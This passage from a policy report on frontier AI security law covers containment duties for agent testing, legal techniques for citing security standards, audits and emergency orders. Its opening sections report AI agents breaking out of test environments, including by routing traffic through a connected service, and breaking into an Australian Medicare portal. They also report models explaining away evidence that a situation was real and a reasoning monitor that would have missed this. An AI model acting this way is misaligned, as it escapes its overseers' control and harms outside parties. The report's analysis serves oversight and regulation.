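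Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had said they believed everything was simulated. Its later assessment found that the models had tended to explain away good evidence that the situation was real, and that tests before release had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. One new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's reasoning. At least one monitor should therefore judge an agent only by its actions and network traffic.

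According to the same assessment, Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. Casar had objected to an earlier version of this claim because nobody outside Anthropic could test it without the logs. Anthropic has since published the record of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to give METR broad access, so outsiders can now check at least part of the claim.

### The Australian Medicare portal

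The Medicare case was mainly a failure to detect and disclose a breach. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* says that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It had internet access, and nothing stopped it when it moved from reading public pages to breaking into a server.

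The agent retrieved non-public statistics and read parts of the portal's internal files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. The harm was therefore modest, but Services Australia, which runs the portal, didn't know about it.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12. It told the agency on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. It emailed an address meant for public tips, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent, a delay for which the government shares the blame.

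Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach on its own. By then OpenAI had confirmed that agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

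OpenAI says it now notifies victims immediately and keeps them updated. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now sounds when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* says the alarm let the company alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

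### Duties to write into the containment section

Before each test, the developer should check that the test environment is isolated by trying to break out of it. Anthropic asks its outside testers to have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second closed environment. The same rules should apply to contractors that build or run tests, and the plan should name the employee who checks their work.

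Each agent should get only the access its task needs (least privilege), under its own credentials. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the software service. Separate logins make it easier to see which agent did what and to cut one off without stopping the rest.

**Network limits.** The plan should block outgoing connections by default and cover indirect paths. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet connection, but the agents could still reach the internet by sending requests through a service that had one. An agent that needs the web should have a list of permitted actions as well as permitted sites. The Medicare agent, for example, could have visited the portal's public pages without causing harm.

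**Shutdown.** Staff on duty need authority to stop a test without asking the team that wants the results. If nobody responds to a serious alert, the test should stop automatically. OpenAI says it is working on this. The developer should also rehearse shutdowns, because an agent with administrator access may be able to interfere with the controls.

**Notice to victims.** State laws require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, so the plan needs a separate commitment to notify the people affected. The deadline should run from the first credible sign that an agent entered someone else's systems, because establishing the full facts can take weeks. The developer should send the notice to a named security contact and keep trying until someone acknowledges it. Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, but a false alarm is much easier to recover from than an intrusion that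 goes unreported for months.

### Can a developer specify safeguards in advance?

Developers object that they can't say today which safeguards next year's model will need, because attackers change their methods and new models behave in unexpected ways. Timm and colleagues observe that the strongest safeguards they tested seem to come from more than a year of repeated improvement. A plan that required a specific classifier design could keep that design in use after it was outdated and help attackers study it.

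This is a good argument against prescribing designs, but a plan can leave the design open and still specify the test, the passing score and the response time. The 2026 incidents also involved failures that could have been prevented without new science. Someone could have checked whether Irregular's environment was closed, given on-call staff a rule for stopping a test, or set a deadline for telling Services Australia.

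A company could still choose an easy test, or keep using one after attackers have changed their methods. The plan can reduce this risk by setting a minimum effort for outside testers and letting the company replace a test only with a harder one. Any change to a passing score should apply only to later models, so that nobody can lower it after seeing a bad result.

Tests are less reliable for predicting whether an agent will respect its limits. When Anthropic simulated parts of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The company warns that the results may not carry over to real systems, and even 30 percent would be far too high. A developer should not treat a newer model's better score as a reason to loosen an agent's isolation.

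### A sample table

A developer could summarize this part of its plan in a table like the one below. The figures are illustrative.

| Risk | Safeguard | Test | Release condition | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user seeks help with a biological weapon | Refusal training, and classifiers on every way of reaching the model | An outside team tries to jailbreak the model for six weeks | No jailbreak gets harmful answers to more than 5 percent of test requests | Restrict the affected feature within 24 hours of confirming a failure; withdraw the model if there is no repair in 7 days |
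| A user seeks help with a cyberattack | Identity checks for advanced cyber features, and account monitoring | Staff submit 50 false applications and run 10 mock misuse campaigns | No false application succeeds, and staff detect at least 9 campaigns within a day | Suspend the account within 1 hour of detection |
| An agent leaves its test environment | Isolation, separate credentials, blocked outgoing connections and live monitoring | A supervised escape attempt before each series of tests | No test starts until every known way out is closed | Pause within 30 minutes of a serious alert unless staff show it is false |
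| An agent enters an outsider's systems | A duty officer with a list of security contacts | Two unannounced drills a year | The latest drill met the deadline | Notify the victim within 48 hours of the first credible sign, then update it weekly |

The last two rows apply from the start of training, so their "release condition" determines when a test may begin. If a developer applied them only before a public launch, they would not cover the period when the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened.

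## Referring to a security standard in law

A developer chooses the limits and passing scores in its security plan unless a law sets a minimum. Legislatures usually refer to a standard that someone else maintains rather than write hundreds of technical controls into a statute. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The wording of the reference can determine whether the duty stays fixed for decades or changes whenever a private committee votes to revise the standard.

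A drafter has six main options.

| Technique | Who decides | How fast it can change | Does a developer know what to do? | Can a court apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite a dated edition | The legislature | Slowly, by a new law | Yes, if the text is specific | Easily |
| Cite a standard "as amended" | The publisher | As fast as the publisher revises it | Yes, but the duty can change without a vote | Easily, if the reference is constitutional |
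| Let an agency set or approve the standard | The agency | In months or years | Yes, once a rule exists | Yes, though it may first hear a challenge to the rule |
| Presume conformity if a standard is met | The publisher and the body that accepts its text | As fast as both can act | Yes, if it follows the standard | Easily for followers, less so for others |
| Make the developer explain its use of standards | The developer | At once | It knows what to disclose | It can penalize silence but not weak security |
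| Require "reasonable security" | A court, usually after a failure | Case by case | Only roughly | Yes, but results vary |

### Citing a dated edition

A clause of this kind could read:

> A large frontier developer shall apply the high-impact baseline in NIST Special Publication 800-53B (October 2020) to every system that holds nonpublic model weights.

SP 800-53 is a catalog of about 1,000 controls and enhancements, and no organization applies them all. A statute that cited only this catalog would leave the developer to choose which ones to apply. A separate publication, SP 800-53B, selects about 370 of them for systems whose failure would do severe harm.

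Many of the selected controls also leave values blank, such as how often to run a test. Whoever fills in these values largely determines the level of protection, so the drafter should set the important ones in a schedule to the act or name an official to set them.

A court can apply this clause by comparing what the developer did with the 2020 edition, but that edition may become outdated. In 2022, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed to update a forklift rule that still cited a design standard from 1969. A dated reference works best for things that change slowly, such as the construction of a secure room or the certification of an encryption device. It would work poorly for a limit on outbound data, because better compression could make the limit obsolete in a year.

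### Citing future editions

To avoid that problem, a drafter might write:

> A large frontier developer shall comply with ISO/IEC 27001, as amended, within 12 months after the publication of each amendment.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes this standard with a partner body, is a private organization. The clause would let ISO change American law without any decision by an American official, and courts may find that unconstitutional.

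In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger part of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. The Court has been more tolerant of private involvement when a public body makes the final decisions. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it accepted a private company's role in calculating telephone subsidies because the Federal Communications Commission made the decisions.

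A dispute over horse racing rules shows how much that final say matters. Congress had let a private authority write national rules, subject to approval by the Federal Trade Commission. A federal appeals court struck down the law in November 2022, largely because the commission could not change the rules itself. Congress gave the commission that power the next month, and a different appeals court upheld the amended law in 2023.

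State constitutions can be stricter. In 1919, the Kansas Supreme Court rejected a statute that made electricians follow a private national code. Citing a government publisher's standard instead doesn't fully remove the doubt. If Illinois required compliance with every future edition of a NIST publication, it would hand its lawmaking power to a federal agency that Illinois voters do not control.

Federal agencies have less room than legislatures here. Under the Office of the Federal Register's rules, a regulation that cites an outside publication covers only the approved edition. The safest solution for any drafter is to require a public decision on each new one:

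> Within 90 days after a new edition is published, the Director shall adopt it, adopt it with changes, or reject it. A new edition has no effect under this section until the Director adopts it.

This adds some work for the Director and delays each update by up to three months. But it lets the developer know the date its duty changes, and lets a court identify the official who changed it.

### Public access to the text

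People should be able to read the law without paying for it, but many standards bodies rely on income from selling copies of their standards. ISO charges for its standards, while publications from NIST and ETSI, a European standards body, are free.

The leading American case is *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*. Three standards organizations sued a nonprofit that had posted their standards online after governments incorporated them into law. In September 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington held that this noncommercial posting was fair use, a copyright defense. The court did not hold that a standard loses its copyright when a law cites it, so a commercial publisher might get a different result. The decision also does not bind courts in other parts of the country.

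The European Union's highest court reached a similar practical result in March 2024, on different grounds. It held that the European Commission had to give access to harmonized standards, which have a formal role in EU law, because of the public interest in knowing the law.

A US drafter can avoid the question by citing a standard that is free to read. If the only suitable standard must be bought, the statute should bar the agency from adopting it until the publisher agrees to provide a free copy online. Free access matters less to a frontier developer, which can afford any standard, than to researchers, journalists and injured people who want to know whether the developer met the standard.

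### Giving an agency the power to decide

The third option is to name an official and state what the official's standard must achieve. For weights, a drafter could borrow RAND's description of a criminal group:

> The Director shall by rule set minimum requirements that would likely prevent theft of nonpublic model weights by ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. The Director may adopt all or part of an outside standard, shall review the rule each year, and may issue an emergency amendment that lasts no more than 180 days.

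The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill, would have directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to work with NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) to "develop or identify" standards for protecting model weights. Developers would have had to implement those standards or pay up to $1 million a day. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the bill in December 2024, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended.

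"Develop or identify" is good drafting because it lets an agency adopt a sound existing standard or write its own if there is none. The rest of the security provision was weaker. It did not say which attackers the standards should stop, and it gave CISA no deadline, although the same bill gave the Commerce Department only a year to issue standards for adversarial testing. The bill also covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", so a developer could have argued that it did not apply to a model still used only for the developer's own research, which may be the model most worth stealing.

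An agency can write guidance quickly. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI agents, about twelve weeks after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Some groundwork came before the disclosure, since NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents in May, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

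Binding rules take longer because the agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its final choice, and companies can then sue. The statute also needs to grant the power clearly. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer accept an agency's reading of a law merely because the law is ambiguous.

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then compared several ways of governing frontier AI security. They rated government-enforced standards highest for security and compliance, but worst for the burden on industry. Industry-led certification scored "medium-low" on security because the bodies setting the standards might weaken them to attract members. These ratings are the researchers' judgments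 about regimes that do not yet exist for AI, but the reasoning is persuasive because a company can leave a voluntary scheme that becomes too demanding.

### Presuming conformity

A presumption gives developers a reliable way to comply without forcing them all to use it:

> The Director shall presume that a developer meets the duty in section 4 if it meets a standard on the Director's list, to the extent that the standard covers that duty. The Director may rebut the presumption with evidence that the developer's security is inadequate.

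The words "to the extent" prevent a standard on passwords from excusing a developer's failure to lock its data center. The second sentence lets the Director act when attackers find a weakness that the standard does not address. The clause binds only the Director. The drafter should decide separately and openly whether meeting a standard should also protect a company from an injured person's lawsuit.

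The European Union has long regulated products in this way. A law sets a broad requirement, and the Commission asks European standards bodies to work out the details. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonized standard. A company that meets the standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a company that uses another method has to show that it works.

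Article 40 of the AI Act extends this system to general-purpose models. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also lets a provider rely on a code of practice until a harmonized standard is available. That code is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed as adequate in August 2025.

Adherence to the code is weaker evidence of compliance than conformity with a harmonized standard. The code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory could meet its own Security Goal, and the Commission could still find the goal too low for the model. Signing the code without implementing the promised controls would be even weaker evidence.

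A company that signs the code still benefits, because it knows what evidence the Commission expects and the Commission must take its commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, as Meta must after declining to sign in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show compliance with the act's transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

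### When the standards are late

A presumption is useful only once the standard is finished. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It wanted them by April 2025, more than a year before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the bodies fell well behind.

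The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, citing the missing standards as a main reason. The amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 (a 16-month delay) for systems that the AI Act lists by their use, and on August 2, 2028 (a one-year delay) for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

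The delay was defensible, since companies would otherwise have had to guess how regulators would interpret broad requirements. But it left people without protection by the date the legislature had promised. Companies also learned that a missing standard can postpone a duty, which gives them an incentive to delay standards when their own engineers sit on the committees that write them.

The security duty for general-purpose models began on time in August 2025. It did not depend on the high-risk standards, and the code of practice had appeared a few weeks before. An American statute can get the same protection from a fallback clause:

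> Until the first rule under this section takes effect, a large frontier developer shall maintain reasonable security for nonpublic model weights. Delay in issuing a rule or publishing a standard does not suspend this duty.

### Explanations and reasonable security

California, New York and Illinois make developers explain how they use outside standards. A short, general answer can satisfy the California version, but a drafter could ask for much more without setting a minimum level of security:

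> For each standard that the Director lists, the developer shall state the edition it applies, the systems covered, each control it omits and why, and the value it has chosen wherever the standard lets the developer set one.

A developer could write that it omits two-person approval because engineers dislike it, and a court could not object, but the developer would find this awkward to write. The clause changes what outsiders and the board know, which may be enough to embarrass a careless company into improving. A government with few technical staff could also administer it easily, and it would produce the comparisons that an agency needs before it writes a binding rule.

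"Reasonable security" is the oldest and broadest of the six:

> A large frontier developer shall maintain reasonable administrative, technical and physical security for nonpublic model weights, taking into account the harm theft could cause, the likely attackers, and the cost of further protection.

The three factors help a court, and the clause never goes out of date, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a developer needs a shielded server room. Officials sometimes reduce this uncertainty by issuing guidance. In 2016, California's attorney general said that an organization lacked reasonable security if it failed to apply all the relevant controls on a well-known list of 20. That opinion concerned ordinary data protection, but a regulator could issue similar guidance on protecting model weights.

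Two federal cases show that a judge can more easily use a reasonableness test to condemn past conduct than to tell a company what to do next. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission pursue a hotel company over poor cybersecurity, although no regulation specified the controls the company should have had. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a "reasonably designed" security program, because the order was too vague to enforce. A regulator that wants a developer to fix a weakness should therefore specify the required control and the deadline.

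### What a statute could cite today

No finished standard specifies which attackers a frontier developer must protect its model weights against. The best-known documents are written for every kind of organization, and most of the newer ones about AI are drafts or voluntary guidance.

SC Media's *NIST’s new control overlays aim to bolster cybersecurity for AI systems* lists data integrity, model transparency and adversarial attacks among the concerns of NIST's planned AI overlays. Theft of a frontier model is a different problem, though some of the same controls would help.

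A second NIST draft, SP 800-239, analyzes threats to AI data centers. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* reports that the draft divides responsibility among operators, tenants and model owners but emphasizes the operators' duties. Many developers train models in other companies' data centers, so a statute that cited this draft would need to specify the developer's own duties. NIST also published a preliminary profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, predicts that regulators and plaintiffs may use that profile as a benchmark even though it is not binding.

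The October practices come closest to addressing the failures of 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says that, under these practices, developers should expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations. The practices also treat copying of model weights as a particular concern and recommend single-use infrastructure and a strict list of permitted network connections. Their main definition excludes actions an agent takes because an attacker planted instructions for it, so a statute that borrowed the definition would need a second one for those cases. The practices also let a training run begin once the company's leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment, which is sensible advice for a careful company but would not work as a legal minimum.

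| Text | Status | What it lacks for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Final; Revision 5 (2020), with an update in August 2025; free | Controls specific to model weights; many values left open |
| NIST's AI overlays on SP 800-53 | In development in early 2026 | A finished text to cite |
| NIST SP 800-239, AI data centers | Initial public draft; comments closed September 25, 2026 | Binding language, and a full set of duties for the developer |
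| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft; comments closed January 30, 2026 | A level of protection; it sets priorities for all users of AI |
| NIST, NSA and CISA incident practices | Published October 16, 2026; voluntary | An outside test of whether containment is good enough |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Final; third edition (2022), amended 2024; priced | Any required level of resistance to attack |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Final; first edition (2023); priced | Detailed security controls; it covers the management of AI generally |
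| ETSI EN 304 223 | Final European standard, released around the start of 2026; free | A level for the most dangerous models; it is a baseline for AI systems of all kinds |

ISO/IEC 27001 is the standard a legislature could most easily misunderstand, because companies can be certified against it. The certificate shows that an auditor found a working system for managing security risks within a scope that the company defined. A developer could certify its offices and customer service but leave out its training computers. The developer also decides which risks to accept. A statute that cites the standard should therefore define the scope as every system that holds the model weights, and separately specify the class of attacker that those systems must be able to resist.

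The ETSI standard sets out 13 principles covering a system from design to retirement. Some of its provisions leave the developer to judge what protection is proportionate. The standard is a European standard but not a harmonized standard under the AI Act, so a developer that meets it is not presumed to have satisfied Article 55.

Researchers have tried to fill some of these gaps by adapting general standards. Barrett and colleagues based their guidance on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894, which they call generic, and in 2025 they expanded the guidance's material on protecting weights. Thiergart and colleagues adapted SP 800-53 in their draft SL5 standard. An agency could draw on this work, but a legislature should not cite it directly, because it is hard to turn into pass-or-fail duties and no public body controls its revision.

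A drafter could cite the SP 800-53B baseline as a temporary minimum and direct an agency to add requirements for weights and containment within a year. The baseline alone would not stop a capable state attacker, but it would require every developer to take basic security measures.

### The electricity precedent

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) shows how an industry can write binding security standards under public control. NERC began as a voluntary body of power companies. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, partly because companies had not followed NERC's voluntary rules. Congress made reliability standards mandatory in 2005 and gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) the authority to approve them.

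A team of industry experts drafts each standard. Companies and other interested groups then vote in segments, which are weighted so that the largest class of member cannot outvote the others. A standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. NERC's board adopts the text and sends it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to address a particular threat, but it cannot write the standard itself. Once a standard is in force, NERC and its regional bodies audit companies and can fine them, subject to FERC's review.

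FERC approved the first eight cybersecurity standards, known as the critical infrastructure protection standards, in January 2008. The industry's draft drew on its expertise, but it also allowed companies to apply "reasonable business judgment" in carrying out the standards. FERC ordered NERC to remove that phrase because it would have let a company cite cost as an excuse for weak security.

Penalties have been substantial. In 2019, NERC filed a settlement in which an unnamed power company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards. The law originally set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, and that figure rises with inflation.

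The system's main weakness is that it is slow. FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on supply-chain security in July 2016. NERC submitted one in September 2017, FERC approved it in October 2018, and companies had to comply from October 2020, after a three-month extension during the pandemic. The process took more than four years from order to compliance date, during which a frontier developer would replace its best model several times.

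The voting system would also work badly for AI. NERC's voters include large and small utilities, power producers, customers and public bodies, whose interests often conflict. If five frontier developers voted on a security standard and approval took two-thirds, any two could block it. Power companies also have less reason to resist a standard than a developer racing its rivals does, because they can often recover security costs through regulated prices.

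A legislature that copies NERC for AI should keep the division of labor and change the deadlines and the votes. Independent security specialists should hold enough seats that the developers cannot block a draft. The agency also needs the power that FERC lacks:

> If the standards organization does not submit an adequate standard within 180 days after the Director's order, the Director shall write and issue one.

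The developers would then have a good reason to finish on time, because they would probably prefer their own draft to the Director's.

### "Widely-accepted" approaches in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the US House bill that would create a federal duty to have a security plan, uses looser wording than any of the sample clauses above. Its July text requires a plan to include information on how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" for reducing risk. The bill does not define "widely-accepted" or specify whose acceptance counts.

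The phrase has an advantage because a better control can become part of the duty without an amendment if developers and security experts adopt it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI companies, praised the bill for not fixing one testing method in the statute. Fathom has an interest in a market for verifiers, but the objection to fixed methods is sound. The objection is much weaker against a required result, because Congress could require protection from a criminal group and leave developers free to choose how to provide it.

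A "widely accepted" standard can let an industry this small set its own minimum. Suppose four of five frontier developers let one engineer export weights in an emergency, and the fifth always requires two. Only the single-engineer rule is "widely accepted" in the ordinary sense, so a developer that followed it would have a good argument that it had complied, even though the two-engineer rule is safer. Any new control would have the same disadvantage until most companies used it. Developers could keep the minimum low without conspiring, simply by matching one another's practices.

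The words "national" and "international" limit this somewhat, because a court could read the phrase to require all three kinds of source, not industry habits alone. But a company could meet that requirement by citing ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, neither of which requires a particular level of protection for weights. The phrase also omits "standards", which California's law uses, so an informal method that a few companies share might count.

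The bill's regulations on minimum requirements could solve the problem. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could use them to name the accepted texts, fill in their blanks and reject industry practices that are too weak, as FERC did in 2008. The bill's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation with each day counted separately, would then be a serious threat. But the bill leaves unclear whether plans must follow the regulations. If a court decided they need not, a developer could avoid the penalty by describing how it uses whatever its competitors use.

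A definition would remove most of the risk:

> "Widely-accepted" describes a text that the Under Secretary has listed by edition after finding that it would materially help a developer withstand the attackers named in the developer's plan. Frontier developers' use of the text is not sufficient evidence for that finding.

Congress will probably have a chance to add this definition. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. By December 1, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might advance it without him, according to a Politico story summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The reported changes concern state law, incident reports and AI systems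 that help build their successors. The summary mentions no change to the wording on accepted practices. If the bill lapses in January, Trahan could add the definition when she reintroduces it in the new Congress, where her party will control both chambers.

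## Checking that a plan is adequate and carried out

An examiner of a security plan has to check whether the developer followed it (compliance) and whether it was good enough to begin with (adequacy). Suppose a plan caps the data leaving the servers that hold a model's weights at 1 gigabyte a day. The examiner can check compliance by reading the logs of the limiters that enforce the cap. To check adequacy, the examiner also has to estimate how small a useful copy of the model could be. If it could be 20 gigabytes, a thief could take it in 20 days without exceeding the cap, so a developer that fully complied could still lose the model.

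Checking whether a developer follows its security plan is much easier than checking whether the plan is adequate, because the plan itself sets the standard for compliance. Checking adequacy means judging what attackers can do and how much risk is acceptable, which current American laws don't require.

### Which laws ask about adequacy

California and New York can penalize a developer for breaking its plan or misrepresenting its compliance with it, but neither requires an outside audit. In Illinois, according to National Law Review, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, to evaluate whether it has substantially complied with the act and to assess its internal controls. A developer that faithfully follows a weak plan should therefore pass. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted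 copy, and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The word "substantially" also gives the auditor a lot of discretion. If a plan requires two people to approve every export of weights, and the company follows that rule 9,999 times out of 10,000, most people would call that substantial compliance, even though the one exception could be the export in which the weights were stolen. An auditor should report every failure of a control that guards the weights, however rare such failures are.

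California has also considered regulating the auditors. In 2025, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405, which proposed a state registry where AI auditors would enroll, along with a way for the public to report misconduct. This would make it harder for auditors with bad records to keep finding clients. The bill would not by itself make frontier developers hire an auditor, and enrolling would not show that an auditor can recognize an insecure data center.

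European law provides for direct checks on whether a plan is adequate. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and tell a developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model.

The House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require every large developer to undergo a compliance audit, but only very large developers would need a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to check that their plans are adequate. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the compliance auditor would not have to be an IVO but would have to show basic competence. Some version of auditing looks likely to survive in Congress. Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing, as Saxena reported.

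### What other industries learned

The clearest lesson from the security regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied is not to rely on a company's assessment of its own security. For years, the US health department mostly let health care providers assess themselves under HIPAA, the federal law on patient data. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found failings such as missing multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an outside assessor.

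Outside checks can fail too. Businesses that handle payment cards have to pass scans for security flaws, but evaluations found that some scanners missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses sometimes got certificates. An examiner of a frontier developer should test the monitoring tools as well as read their output.

Many regimes are also understaffed. HIPAA covers more than a million organizations, yet the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while breaches rose sharply. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, was so slow that some agencies used services it had not approved. Frontier AI would be easier to cover because 60 investigators would be enough to assign 12 to each of five developers, but it would be hard to find 60 people with the right skills.

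Mitch and colleagues also found that regulators rarely punish companies. They usually give a company time to fix the problem. Auditors often also act as advisers. Companies are more open with an auditor who helps them, but an auditor who designed a control is badly placed to criticize it later.

The researchers could not say which approach works best because little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies became. Their evidence is also limited because they interviewed few current employees of AI companies.

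### RAND's four models

From these cases, Mitch and colleagues built three imaginary compliance regimes for AI and added a fourth option without binding rules.

Under **government-enforced standards**, Congress would give an institute in the Commerce Department authority over AI security. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to submit a plan for protecting them against attacks by states. The institute would approve the plan, inspect the sites and have government hackers attack the systems. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours and file a risk report every quarter. The institute would thus check both whether the plan is adequate and whether the developer follows it. A developer that failed would have a deadline to fix the problem, for instance 30 days for a critical flaw, before it faced a fine. Some flaws could let a thief steal the weights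 before the deadline, so the institute would also need the power to order a system offline immediately.

**Authorization for federal use** would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. The White House budget office could start this without a new law by changing government purchasing rules. An accredited assessor would test each developer, and the government would stop buying from any developer that failed. The required protection would depend on the government data involved, rising to RAND's SL5 for secret intelligence. This is a sensible way to protect the government's own work, but it would not cover developers that sell nothing to federal agencies, however dangerous their models are.

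An **industry consortium** would write standards, accredit auditors and publish a list of certified members. Its rules would probably be practical and up to date because engineers who run these systems would write them. But a developer could refuse to join, or leave. The consortium's main sanction would be publicly removing a member from its list, which it would hesitate to do because it would depend on a handful of members.

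Under **self-regulation with closer government help**, developers would set their own security. The government would share intelligence about attackers, help write standards, and open its testing and staff-vetting programs to AI companies.

| Model | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
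| Industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings are rough, and elsewhere in the report the researchers call the consortium's burden moderate. They write that the choice depends mainly on how dangerous a policymaker expects frontier AI to be. A policymaker who worries about states stealing weights has little reason to choose any option but the one in the first row, since the others are voluntary. The help described in the last row, especially with vetting staff, is worth having under any of the options.

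### Compliance audits and IVOs in the House bill

The July text from the US House of Representatives bars a compliance auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor must get access to staff, systems and unredacted documents. The audit report must describe every material departure from the plan, and a lead auditor must sign it.

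An IVO would have a larger job, including judging the risk from models that only the company's own staff use. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time so that the developer could not negotiate the final wording first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any weakness, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the fix is enough. If new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have to report that within a week. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

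The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate repair. This is a good incentive, and it matters because the bill would shield IVOs from most lawsuits. It may also push IVOs to recommend every repair they can think of, because an unnecessary warning would hurt them less than a missed problem.

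The bill is weaker on making developers fix the problems an IVO finds. A developer must answer the IVO's report or face a fine, but section 5 sets no fine for leaving the weakness in place. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some repairs mandatory. Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, has asked Congress to let the government press companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That would improve the bill, and Congress could do it by adding one sentence that lets the Under Secretary set a deadline for a recommended repair and fine a developer that misses it.

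According to Lau and colleagues, the version that Representative Lori Trahan is drafting would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

### Emergency orders

If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. According to the sponsors' summary from the US House of Representatives, a provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

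An order can restrict a model without shutting it down. For example, it could forbid a developer from running the model on any server that lacks an outbound data limit. It would normally cover modified versions too, so the developer could not avoid it by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

This power is useful against a model that is about to cause harm, but much less useful against poor weight security. A developer may have weak defenses for years without any sign of an imminent theft, and once someone has stolen the weights, an order to the developer can't recover the copy. The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress should be sure that the threshold is right before it rules out the alternatives.

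### Comparing the penalties

Public penalties differ widely in size, and in what a developer has to do to incur one.

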